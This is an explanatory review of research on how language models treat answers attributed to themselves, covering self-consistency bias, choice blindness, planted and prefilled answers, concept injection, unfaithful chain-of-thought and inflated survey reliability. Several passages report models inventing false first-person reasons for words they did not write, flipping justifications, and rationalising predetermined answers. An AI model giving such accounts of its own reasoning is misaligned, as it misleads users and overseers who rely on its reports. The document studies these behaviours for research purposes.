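GPT-4o differed from the other models. Without advice, it changed its answer 35.2% of the time when that answer was hidden and 0.7% when it was shown, but with contrary advice it changed its answer almost as often when it was shown as when it was hidden. The bias also appeared in o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, though the team could afford only 150 questions per condition for that model. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it, and the team did not analyse it further.

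Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the model was just copying its visible answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer, so it was still processing the question. It kept the wrong answer in the other quarter of trials, although the adviser may also have backed it in some of those.

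### Giving the answer to another model

When the team then told the model that the first answer had come from another language model of similar size, the bias almost disappeared. The model departed from that answer in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and in 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a "drive for self-consistency" rather than from anchoring on any visible answer.

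Gemma kept its own earlier answer and disregarded the other model's. This is strange if its responses were aimed only at getting the latitude right. Its first answer came from information it still has, so seeing that answer again should add nothing, while the other model's answer might add something.

However, the researchers changed more than whose answer it was. They called the other model "LLM 1" and said its accuracy was unknown, whereas the original version said nothing about the accuracy of the model's own answers. The adviser became "LLM 2", with a stated accuracy. An answer of unknown quality is easy to set aside next to advice of known quality, so a fairer comparison would also have told the model that the accuracy of its own answer was unknown. They also seem to have run this test only on Gemma 3 12B.

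A cleaner change of label had a smaller effect. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. When a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option, which the same model had been told to write in another session. The argument appeared either with no author named or with a note that "this reasoning was produced by you" when asked the same question earlier. With the note, the average share of correct answers that the models abandoned rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. For GPT-5.1, it rose from 23.4% to 30.4%. The rise was largest for Qwen3.5-4B, at 18.7 points, and smallest for Llama-3.1-8B, which already abandoned 97% of its correct answers without the note.

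In this experiment, attributing the opposing argument to the model itself made the argument more persuasive, even though it contradicted the answer the model had just given. This should not happen if models simply defend their visible answers. But Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test a version that credited the argument to another model, so part of the effect could come from naming any author at all.

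### One rating, three owners

Moral dilemmas have no correct answer for the model to recover. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) used 78 of them, including whether a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three should get a hospital bed first. The model rated its preference from 1 (strongly for one option) to 7 (strongly for the other). They first recorded the probability of each rating with nothing else in the context. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose probabilities aren't available, they estimated them from 20 answers.

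Wang and Koch then presented the dilemma afresh, adding the line "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." Other versions replaced "your" with "the user's" or "another AI assistant's". In every version, the rating was made up and differed from the one the model had originally given the highest probability. They counted a *commitment* when the made-up rating became more probable than that original one.

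The table shows how often each model committed. The last column lists the attributions whose rates were reliably lower than the rate for "your".

| Model | "Your" | "The user's" | "Another AI assistant's" | Reliably lower than "your" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% | Both |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2% | 60.8% | 48.8% | Both |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.2% | Other AI |
| Phi-4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 10.2% | Other AI |
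| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% | Other AI |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3% | 14.1% | 10.3% | Both |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% | Both |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% | Both |

All eight models adopted a rating more often when it was described as their own ("your") than when it was attributed to another AI. The regression confirmed this for seven of them. It could not give a usable estimate for Qwen-2.5, which adopted the rating in every "your" trial, but the margins of error around its two rates are far apart. The difference between "your" and "the user's" was reliable in only five models.

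No model followed the user's rating more often than its own. Sycophancy is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, since a sycophantic model should give the user's view the most weight. Copying can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-4o had the same digit in its context each time but adopted it 91% of the time under one attribution and 17% under another.

The effect is much weaker in the newer models when measured in percentage points, as Wang and Koch stress, but not always when measured as a ratio. When the wording changed from "your" to "another AI assistant's", GPT-4o's rate fell by 74 points and GPT-5.4's by 5. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newer models, committed nearly three times as often under "your", while DeepSeek-V3.2, in the older group, did so 1.6 times as often. The newer models adopted few planted ratings from any source, which left little room for a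 large gap in points.

Wang and Koch also tested four models on 20 dilemmas with wording that didn't say whose the earlier answer was, "An earlier response to this question was: 3". On those dilemmas, two of the models committed reliably more often with "your" than without it. GPT-4o committed in 81% of trials with "your" and 11% without it, and Qwen-3.7-Max in 33% and 10%. GPT-5.4's rates were 13% and 5%, but the margins of error overlapped. GPT-5.4-mini committed slightly less often with "your" (19%) than without it (23%).

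They also removed the words "Note that" and "your" separately, and concluded from the pooled results that "your" carried the effect. This fits Qwen-3.7-Max, which committed in 36% of trials with "your" alone. But GPT-4o's rate depended on both phrases. It dropped from 81% to 13% without "your" and to 24% without "Note that", which has nothing to do with ownership. The pooled test partly hid this because GPT-4o contributed only 31 trials with the full wording and 120 with most of the other wordings.

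In a second stage, Wang and Koch argued for the model's original favourite and checked whether the model kept the planted rating it had adopted. Seven models kept between 26% and 47% of the adopted ratings, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. The original attribution seemed to make no difference, so they infer that the source of a position affects whether a model adopts it but not whether the model keeps it. The test supports this only weakly. The second prompt was a new call, so the model had no record of adopting the rating, only another line about an earlier answer. The paper also doesn't make clear whether that line kept the original attribution or was the same in every condition. If it was the same, there was no reason to expect the results to differ.

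### Squaring this with the essay about Putin

These results seem to conflict with those of Cummins and colleagues, who found that ratings of Putin followed an essay's stance whether the model or the user had supplied the essay.

| Study | Earlier text | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | One letter | Named author | No bias when the author was another model |
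| Nikeghbal and colleagues | Argument of 1 to 10 sentences | Whether a note credited it to the model | 7 points more switching with the note |
| Wang and Koch | One digit | Named author | 5 to 74 points between the model and another AI |
| Cummins and colleagues | Essay | Who supplied it | Ratings followed the essay either way |

The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Cummins and colleagues did not report whether the essay changed the ratings by the same amount in both cases. A model could respond to the content and also give it extra weight when the text is its own, as Nikeghbal and colleagues found.

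The amount of content probably matters too. A planted 3 contains no information except that somebody chose it, so its effect has to depend heavily on who that was. A 600-word essay contains arguments and a tone that can affect the next answer whoever wrote them. In the table, authorship has large effects for single characters and a smaller average effect for short arguments, which fits this explanation, but the studies also differ in their models, questions and measures. A direct test would give the same model a bare rating, a rating with one reason and a rating with a full essay, and vary the author of each.

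**Factual and evaluative questions.** In these studies, attribution did not matter only for questions without a right answer. It mattered for latitudes and academic questions as well as for moral dilemmas, but in the study of opinions about a politician, the ratings moved whether or not the model was the author.

A chat model can learn who wrote a text from an explicit statement or from the turn in which the text appears, and neither cue has the stronger effect in every setting. Wang and Koch only stated authorship in words, inside the user's message. Kumaran and colleagues apparently left the answer in the model's own turn but added a label that contradicted this placement, and the label had the stronger effect. Cummins and colleagues mostly moved the text between turns. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated code and actions more favourably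 when these appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's, while an explicit statement of authorship made little difference.

Models may also differ in how they track who wrote each message. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) compares explanations of how chat models distinguish their own messages from those of users and developers. It describes an internal marker, a "self-index", found in some chat models but missing from twelve others.

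This distinction offers another possible explanation for the newer models' resistance. Wang and Koch told each model about a "previous answer" in a conversation that contained none. A model that had become better at noticing unsupported claims would discount that line, but it might still follow an answer that appeared in one of its own turns. Under cumulative administration, a model's earlier questionnaire answers do appear in its own turns, so the low rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 don't show that these models would resist carryover in a survey.

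Developers train chat models to write only the assistant's part of a conversation, though *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) notes that the models can also produce user turns. Rewarding the assistant for behaviour such as following instructions or not contradicting itself could change how much weight the model gives to each speaker. These tendencies can change separately. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), for example, concludes that deferring to a cited source and agreeing with a user are not interchangeable.

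Another of Wang and Koch's experiments fits this explanation. They replaced the line about a previous answer with an instruction, "Consider position 3 on the scale and evaluate it carefully." GPT-5.4 committed in 85% of trials after the instruction and in 12% after the claim about its own answer. Phi-4, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen-3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also followed the instruction more often, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-2.5 followed the supposed earlier answer more often. The newer models are therefore still easy to sway, but with an instruction rather than a claim about their earlier answer. A change in training is a plausible cause, but the study did not compare one model before and after such a change.

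None of the experiments with single letters or digits tested carryover from one questionnaire item to another. Kumaran and colleagues and Wang and Koch asked the same question again, so the model only had to repeat its answer to be consistent. To be consistent on a trust questionnaire, the model would have to work out what its answer about people's honesty implies for a statement about their motives. Whether the earlier answer was the model's own could matter less there.

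### How a model could learn what "you said" means

Kumaran and colleagues describe the model as sticking to its own answer. This may not be evidence of a self with commitments, because a program that predicts conversations between other people would also need to keep track of who said what. If Alice has said that she distrusts strangers, her next remark is more likely than Bob's to fit that view.

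The example of the two speakers, who agree with statements about trust 90% and 10% of the time, shows how large the difference could be. One "agree" made the speaker 90% likely to be the trusting one and a second "agree" 82% likely. Now suppose that the first answer came from somebody else, and that the two people are of the same kind in 60% of conversations. The probability that the second person is trusting is

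0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

and the probability that this person agrees is

0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1 = 0.56

A good predictor should therefore move from 50% to 82% after the speaker's own answer, but only to 56% after another person's. The words "your previous answer" just indicate which case applies. If the two people's views were unrelated, the other person's answer would have no effect on the prediction, much as in the latitude experiment.

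A model could learn this from ordinary dialogue. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compared the wording of successive turns in human conversations and found that speakers resemble their own earlier turns more than their partner's. Language models that took over one speaker's part reproduced this pattern on most of the measures. The study is about style, not opinion, but it shows that models adjust to a particular speaker even when that speaker was a person rather than the model.

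The effect of a choice on people's later preferences also depends on a sense of ownership. Hagège, Chammat and colleagues (2018) report in *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance* that people who choose between two things they like about equally later rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower, but only if they correctly remember which they chose. This held for both patients with amnesia and healthy participants.

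The models relied on what they were told about who had given an earlier answer, whether or not it was true. Wang and Koch's models adopted ratings they had never given once a sentence credited those ratings to them. Gemma no longer stuck to an answer that was apparently its own once a sentence credited it to another model. A model in a new session has no record against which to check such a claim, so experimenters can easily misreport its choices to it.

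## Reasons given for an answer after the fact

Researchers who want to understand a survey answer may ask the respondent, "Why did you answer that?" When they ask a language model this, they also attribute the answer to it. This can matter, since Kumaran and colleagues found that choice-supportive bias nearly vanished when they attributed the earlier answer to another model. Like people, a model may give reasons that played no part in its answer, or explain an answer it never gave.

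### People who defend a choice they never made

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly swapped some of the photographs and asked them to explain their choices. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

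Researchers have also secretly reversed people's answers to questionnaires about moral questions. The respondents noticed between 33% and 50% of the changes, and some defended the opposite of what they had said. Answers that people never gave can also affect their later ones. In other experiments that Wu cites, people carried a false preference for a face into their next choices, and reversed political answers shifted how people intended to vote. Self-perception theory explains this carryover more easily than dissonance theory, because these people knew of no conflict to resolve.

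People can also be wrong about why they made a choice that really was theirs. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by citing differences that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position.

Wu repeated the swap with text. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better reply in each. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected, told them they had picked it and asked why. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One person had picked a reply explaining that Lucifer is called the "morning star" because of the planet Venus. When shown the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

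Someone who doesn't object to a swap may still have noticed it. Nine participants never objected but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some justifications also fitted the reply the person had chosen, even though a different one was on the screen.

### Telling a model that it chose the other reply

Wu then tested 15 models, none released after 2025, on 200 pairs of replies. Each model chose the better reply and explained why. In the next turn, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the other reply and asked why that reply was stronger. The model's real choice and explanation were still in the context.

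Nine of the models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 clearly reversed its justification for a choice. It had chosen Response B and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When Wu told the model that it had preferred A, it replied that "Response A stays focused, clear, and relevant" and criticised B for going off on a tangent. This was unusual, as the model detected 99 of the 100 false claims in that pilot.

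The test is much easier for a model than for a person, because the models had a written record of their choice a few lines earlier, whereas Johansson's participants had only their memory of a face. It would be fairer to compare the models with people who can still see their completed forms. Correcting the false claim shows that a model has used this record, but not that it remembers choosing.

Wu also ran a version in which the model first replied with only a label and no reasoning. This is closer to a questionnaire, where most answers are a single letter or number. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false choice in 51.7% of these trials, up from 1.5% with reasoning. Wu writes in the abstract that removing the reasoning makes blindness "surge from near-zero to over 50%", but the rate rose significantly in only four of the 15 models. Six others detected nearly every false claim with or without the reasoning,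 and one model showed the opposite pattern.

Wu infers that some models detect a false claim by shallow matching against their earlier text. But the label B alone contradicts the claim that the model chose A, so matching should still have worked without the reasoning. The reasoning may have helped because a model that has written a paragraph praising B is unlikely to follow it with one praising A, whereas a single letter constrains what it writes next much less.

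A model could also accept the false choice without being mistaken about what it had chosen. Wu's follow-up asked what made Response A stronger, and a model could treat this as a request to argue for A. Wu adds that models accepted more false choices when their original preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as weak if it went against the human annotators' choice, which doesn't measure how sure the model was.

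In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said the other reply was much better and the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate across 13 models was 91.4%. The other two models are excluded because a coding error had mixed the false claim into this condition for them. Many models therefore corrected a false statement about their choice but abandoned the choice when a user disagreed with it.

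Changing an opinion under pressure is different from being wrong about the past, and it may do little harm when two replies are about equally good. Wu's human participants agreed with the dataset's preferences only 56% of the time. But the result should concern survey researchers, because a model may change its answer instead of explaining it when a follow-up question sounds doubtful.

### Words that the model did not write

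An experimenter can also plant an answer and then ask the model whether it meant to give that answer. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. In one example, Lindsey gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence about a crooked painting and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced it to say "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, Claude said that it was an accident.

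Claude could have worked this out by rereading the text, since "bread" has nothing to do with a crooked painting. Or it could have used its own internal activity from before the word appeared, which already contained a prediction of what would come next. To find out which, Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that represented "bread" in the model. He then used a technique called *concept injection*, adding this pattern to the model's activity while it processed the sentence about the painting and leaving the text unchanged.

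Claude now accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason, claiming it had been thinking of a short story in which the word came after a line about a crooked painting. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairings of a sentence with a forced word. Injecting the matching concept made Claude Opus 4.1 disown the forced word significantly less often, but only in certain layers slightly over halfway through the network. Injecting it after the forced word had no similar effect. The reduction was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in most other models.

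This suggests that Claude does more than reread the transcript. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) proposes that Claude compares the word it had predicted with the word that appeared, though the paper calls this speculative. Such a comparison would show whether the word fitted Claude's prediction, but not why Claude had made that prediction. Claude could therefore have evidence that it "meant" to say a word and still have to invent the reason.

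In a separate experiment, Lindsey injected a concept and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, a widely quoted figure, and it never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this test on large open models. Those models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and they tended to name common, concrete things instead. A model can therefore correctly report a problem with its answer but give a false account of what the problem is.

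A planted survey answer is harder for a model to disown than a planted random word because it always makes sense in context, even if the model would normally have given a different answer. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested models on low-stakes questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn.

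When asked a simple question and made to answer without reasoning first, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned unaltered text. With the most effective prompting the team tried, it disowned 95% of the insertions made in its reasoning.

Inserting text in an earlier turn is most like planting a questionnaire answer. In 28% of those cases, Claude returned to its usual preference but still said that the planted answer was its own. In 4%, it denied writing the planted answer but stuck with it. Across eight models, whether a model disowned the text was almost unrelated to whether it resisted the text's influence (a correlation of 0.08). Unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models disowned the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. Asking a model whether it wrote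 a planted answer therefore can't tell a researcher whether that answer affected it.

The questions Wang and colleagues chose also limit how far the result applies to surveys. They tested only preferences that were already stable across wordings. Without a firm preference, the model would have had no usual answer to return to. In the earlier-turn version, they also asked for "one final answer", which may have prompted the model to reconsider.

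Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, altered replies while models were writing them. Nineteen open models answered 100 simple factual questions. Every time a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with a word such as "scarf" or "rowboat", and the model had to continue from there. Cetoli tried 100 unrelated words and the phrase "Mandela effect", a popular name for a shared false memory, for 10,100 trials per model.

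Three other language models judged the replies by majority vote. Depending on the model tested, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, and 1% to 46% remarked that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% of all the judged replies stated that a word had been replaced, and no model's share exceeded 1.3%.

Some of the models gave innocent explanations instead. Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered a question about how many days there are in a week, but the software then replaced its next "the" with "rowboat". The model apologised and claimed it had meant to say "That's all!" Gemma 3 27B explained a stray "scarf" by saying it had been trying to be playful. Qwen2.5-14B attributed a "doormat" in its own answer to a typing error in the user's question.

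Cetoli also measured *surprisal*, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave a token. For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each replacement was higher than in an undisturbed answer, by 0.06 to 0.54. This corresponds to a fall of about 6% to 42% in the typical probability of those tokens. Cetoli concludes that every model registered the change internally, even though almost none could describe it.

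The results support only a narrow reading of that conclusion. A stray word makes the following text harder to predict for any model, even one reading somebody else's answer, so higher surprisal doesn't show that the model detected interference. Typing errors and jokes are also much more common in ordinary text than secret replacements, so they are sensible guesses, but the models didn't present them as guesses. Some gave false first-person accounts of what they had meant. The test covers models with up to about 72 billion parameters and doesn't include any of the leading commercial systems.

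### Explaining before the answer or after it

Shkolnikov found in his experiments on secret choices that a model can accurately report a reason if it is already in the context. When the software had sampled a choice, the model's explanation fit whichever option came up, but when he had put both a choice and a reason in the context beforehand, the model repeated that reason. A single-letter questionnaire answer includes no reason, so a model asked later to explain it can only produce a new one.

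Researchers could instead ask for the reason first. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, compared the two orders in a survey about affordable housing. Three open models played American renters and homeowners with a stated political party. They answered questions about whether they would support a development one-eighth of a mile or two miles away, and how they would vote on it. Depending on the format, they only chose an answer, chose and then explained briefly, or explained and then chose.

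The table shows how often the answers in each explanation format matched those in the corresponding choice-only run, out of 360 comparisons. The last column shows the average change on a four-point scale, with negative numbers meaning less support.

| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice | Change when explanation came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% | −0.16 |
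| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | −0.36 |

Answers given before an explanation matched the direct answers in 79.4% to 98.6% of cases, compared with 64.7% to 79.4% for answers given after one. Some mismatches must be due to chance, because each run was separate and used a temperature of 0.7. Cai and colleagues don't report how often two choice-only runs agreed, which would have measured the chance variation directly.

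The choice-first format gives a rough idea of the noise, because an explanation can't affect a choice the model has already made. Qwen and Gemma rarely changed their answers in this format, so chance is unlikely to account for drops of 17 and 34 points when they explained first. Phi-4's answers differed from its direct answers in about a fifth of cases even when it chose first. Explaining first lowered its agreement with those direct answers by only another 9 points, and its changes towards more and less support almost cancelled out.

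The direct answer is only a baseline for comparison, and none of this shows which answer is truer. Explaining first might help a model take account of the respondent's party and home, or it might lead the model to dwell on whatever is easiest to write about. If the aim is to predict what people would say, researchers need to compare both formats with the answers of similar people. If it is to measure the model's own attitude, they could check which format gives the same answer after changes in wording and order. A format could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

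The explanations also differed depending on whether they came before or after the choice. When they came first, Qwen's mentioned distance 32 percentage points more often and affordability 15 points less often, and Phi-4's mentioned distance 34 points more often. So the considerations a model gives after answering are not a reliable guide to those it would have raised beforehand.

The instruction to explain first might itself have changed the answers, whatever explanation the model then wrote. To separate this effect from that of the explanation, researchers would have to keep the instruction and replace the explanation with a different one.

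### Reasoning that follows a decision

Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it may already be leaning towards that answer. Zhang and colleagues described an early version of this problem, *hallucination snowballing*, in 2023. A model would give a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question and then support it with false claims, some of which it could recognise as false when asked about them separately. More recent experiments instead test whether a model has decided on an answer before it writes anything.

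Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models from 2024 on yes-or-no questions and told them to think step by step, which produces text called a *chain of thought*. The team recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reason. They averaged the activity for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference. This gave them a direction in the model's activity. They could predict the final answer from how closely the model's activity on a new question pointed in that direction.

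The *AUC* measures the quality of this prediction. It is the probability that a randomly chosen question that ended in "yes" has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that ended in "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
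| Does a historical statement contain an anachronism? | 78% | 80% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 86% | 86% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is a statement about sport plausible? | 72% | 82% | 0.81–0.96 |
| Does a conclusion follow logically? | 69% | 78% | 0.69–0.88 |

The question about social behaviour most resembles a survey item. Activity before the reasoning predicted its answers almost perfectly, and the reasoning did not make them more accurate on average. On the logic questions, reasoning improved accuracy and the answers were harder to predict beforehand, so the reasoning seems to have contributed more to the answers.

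Cox and colleagues then added the "yes" or "no" direction to the model's activity as it wrote, a method called *steering*. This often reversed the answer, and worked better than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. The reasoning sometimes changed to suit the new answer. In one example, a model steered towards "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about him on a basketball court seem plausible. In other cases, the facts in the reasoning were true but the conclusion did not follow from them.

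*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports a similar effect in three families of models. Steering the models towards one option made them write reasoning that supported it. This was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics.

Reasoning can change a model's answer even when we can predict that answer in advance. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in no more than 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models often didn't need their reasoning to reach an answer. But when they replaced it with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. This fits the housing survey, where answers given after an explanation often differed from answers given directly.

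The team steered the model at every token, including the final answer, so some reversals may have come from steering that answer directly. In the one model they tested that was trained to reason at length, they could partly predict the answer beforehand but had little success changing it.

Models can also fit their reasoning to an answer when nobody interferes with them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" In each of the 4,834 pairs, answering "yes" to both or "no" to both would be a contradiction. Models sometimes did this consistently and gave plausible arguments each time.

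For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 replies when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. One reason it gave was that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 replies. The reason given in one of these replies was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart.

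The team counted a pair as inconsistent only if one version of the question got far more correct answers than the other and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent on 13.49% of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%, or two pairs. Both models are from early 2025 or before.

Arcuschin and colleagues think that the models often lean towards an answer and then construct an argument for it, but they acknowledge that they haven't established whether the answer causes the argument or the reverse. The wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then produce the answer. In that case, the reasoning would be inconsistent between differently worded questions but would still explain each answer.

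Agreeing with both versions of a comparison is much like agreeing with both "You trust what people say" and "You distrust people". A model could give a sensible reason for each answer, for example by saying that most people are honest in the first case and that some people lie in the second. Anyone who read only one explanation would have no reason to be suspicious. A convincing rationale is therefore weak evidence that the answer reflects a stable attitude, and researchers should also ask for reasons on the reverse-keyed item.

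The comparison with surveys is limited, however. A researcher can look up where rivers are, so two answers of "no" must include a mistake. But someone who agrees moderately with both statements about trust may have mixed feelings, and their reasons may contain no false claim. The models also had no earlier answer to the reversed question in their context, so their lean must have come from their training and the wording of the question. These experiments show that a model can write reasons to suit a decision it has already reached, but they didn't test whether its previous survey answers had determined that decision.

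## How agreement within a session passes for a stable attitude

A researcher who finds that a model's answers to ten questions about trust agree with one another will usually report Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items, the formula is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σₓ²)

where σᵢ² is how much scores on item i vary between respondents and σₓ² is how much their total scores vary. If the items have nothing to do with each other, the variance of the total is just the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If respondents who score high on one item tend to score high on the rest, the totals spread out further and alpha rises towards 1. Psychologists often ask for at least 0.7.

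When the items are interchangeable, alpha also equals the expected correlation between these totals and the same respondents' totals on another ten items of the same kind. That is why people take a high alpha as a sign that a score is reliable. But alpha predicts the results of a later test only if whatever made the answers agree is still present when the respondents take it.

### Ten items and a new speaker each time

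The model from the mixture account continues each session as a speaker who agrees with statements about trust either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability. If it answers yes or no to ten such statements, all worded in the same direction, in each of many sessions, each session becomes a row in the data, as a person would in an ordinary survey.

Across all the sessions, the model says yes to each statement half the time, so each item has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two items in the same session share a speaker, so their covariance is the variance of the speaker's rate, which is 0.4² = 0.16. The correlation between any two items is therefore 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Ten items make 90 ordered pairs, so the total has a variance of 10 × 0.25 + 90 × 0.16 = 16.9, and

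α = 10/9 × (1 − 2.5/16.9) = 0.95

Few published personality scales have an alpha this high. Yet if the researcher repeats the questionnaire in new sessions and pairs each with an earlier one, the two sets of scores correlate at zero, because each new session has a new speaker. If the researcher instead asks each item in its own session, the items no longer share a speaker, so the variance of the total score drops to 2.5 and alpha to zero.

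With people, the same alpha would have been accurate. Suppose that half the population consistently agreed with such statements at a rate of 0.9 and the other half at a rate of 0.1. Their totals on two occasions would have a covariance of 100 × 0.16 = 16 and a correlation of 16/16.9, or about 0.95, which matches alpha.

A model that continues as the trusting speaker every time also has an alpha of zero. Its disposition is as steady as possible, since it answers yes to 90% of the statements in every session, but its answers to different items don't vary together from one session to the next.

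| Respondents | Administration | Alpha | Correlation between two occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a lasting rate of 0.9 or 0.1 | Cumulative | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One model, new speaker each session | Cumulative | 0.95 | 0 |
| One model, new speaker each session | Isolated | 0 | 0 |
| One model, always the trusting speaker | Either | 0 | 0 |

Alpha computed over one model's sessions therefore reflects differences between sessions that run through all the items. A steady disposition appears instead in the average, which is 90% for the last model in the table and 50% for the one before it. Some researchers compute alpha over many models or many assigned characters, which may differ in lasting ways. But if each takes the questionnaire only once, with all the items in one session, alpha mixes any lasting differences with differences in which speaker each one happened to start as. Format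 copying would also raise alpha on a scale with no reverse-keyed items.

### Factors and links between scales

*Factor analysis* is a method for finding a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among many items. It uses the same correlations as alpha, so carryover affects it in the same way. With ten items that all correlate at 0.64, a single component accounts for 68% of their variance and each of the other nine for less than 4%. A researcher would conclude that one trait explains the answers. This is right in a sense, but the trait belongs to a speaker that exists only during that session.

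The same error can affect correlations between different scales. Suppose the questionnaire also has ten statements about generosity, and 80% of trusting speakers are generous but only 20% of distrustful speakers are. If the agreement rates are again 0.9 and 0.1, the trust and generosity totals correlate at 0.57 when the model answers both scales in one session and at zero when it answers them in separate sessions.

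A correlation like 0.57 could easily match the one for people, because the model learned from text by people in whom the two traits go together. We should expect human-like correlations from a good predictor of human text, so they don't show whether the model has either trait.

### The same problem in people

Jack Feldman and John Lynch described this problem in human surveys in 1988 and called it *self-generated validity*. They argued that a questionnaire can create the attitudes it is meant to measure. A person who has never thought about a question works out an answer on the spot, then bases a later answer on it if it comes to mind and seems more relevant than anything else they think of. The answers are then correlated, which appears to confirm the theory that led the researcher to ask those questions together.

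Under cumulative administration, a model automatically meets the first of these conditions because its context contains its earlier answers word for word. The second depends on what else the model can base its answer on. If training has given it a strong leaning on a topic, one earlier answer should influence it less.

Psychologists also study *common method variance*, the part of a correlation between two measures that arises because both were collected in the same way, for example from the same person on the same form. A widely cited 2003 review by Philip Podsakoff and colleagues lists several causes. One is a *consistency motif*, in which respondents try to keep their answers consistent. Another is the respondent's theory of which traits go together. Someone who believes that happy workers are productive may report being both. This second cause is the closer parallel for a language model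 because it requires knowledge of what usually goes together but no wish to look consistent.

The comparison with people is limited because a model may have had no attitude before the survey. Most people who fill in a questionnaire about their job have feelings about the job both before and after, so the questionnaire distorts an attitude that already exists.

### Values on a circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as independence and seeking new experiences, tend to matter to the same people, while values on opposite sides conflict. Surveys in dozens of countries have reproduced this pattern, which makes it a demanding test of whether a model's answers relate to one another as a person's do.

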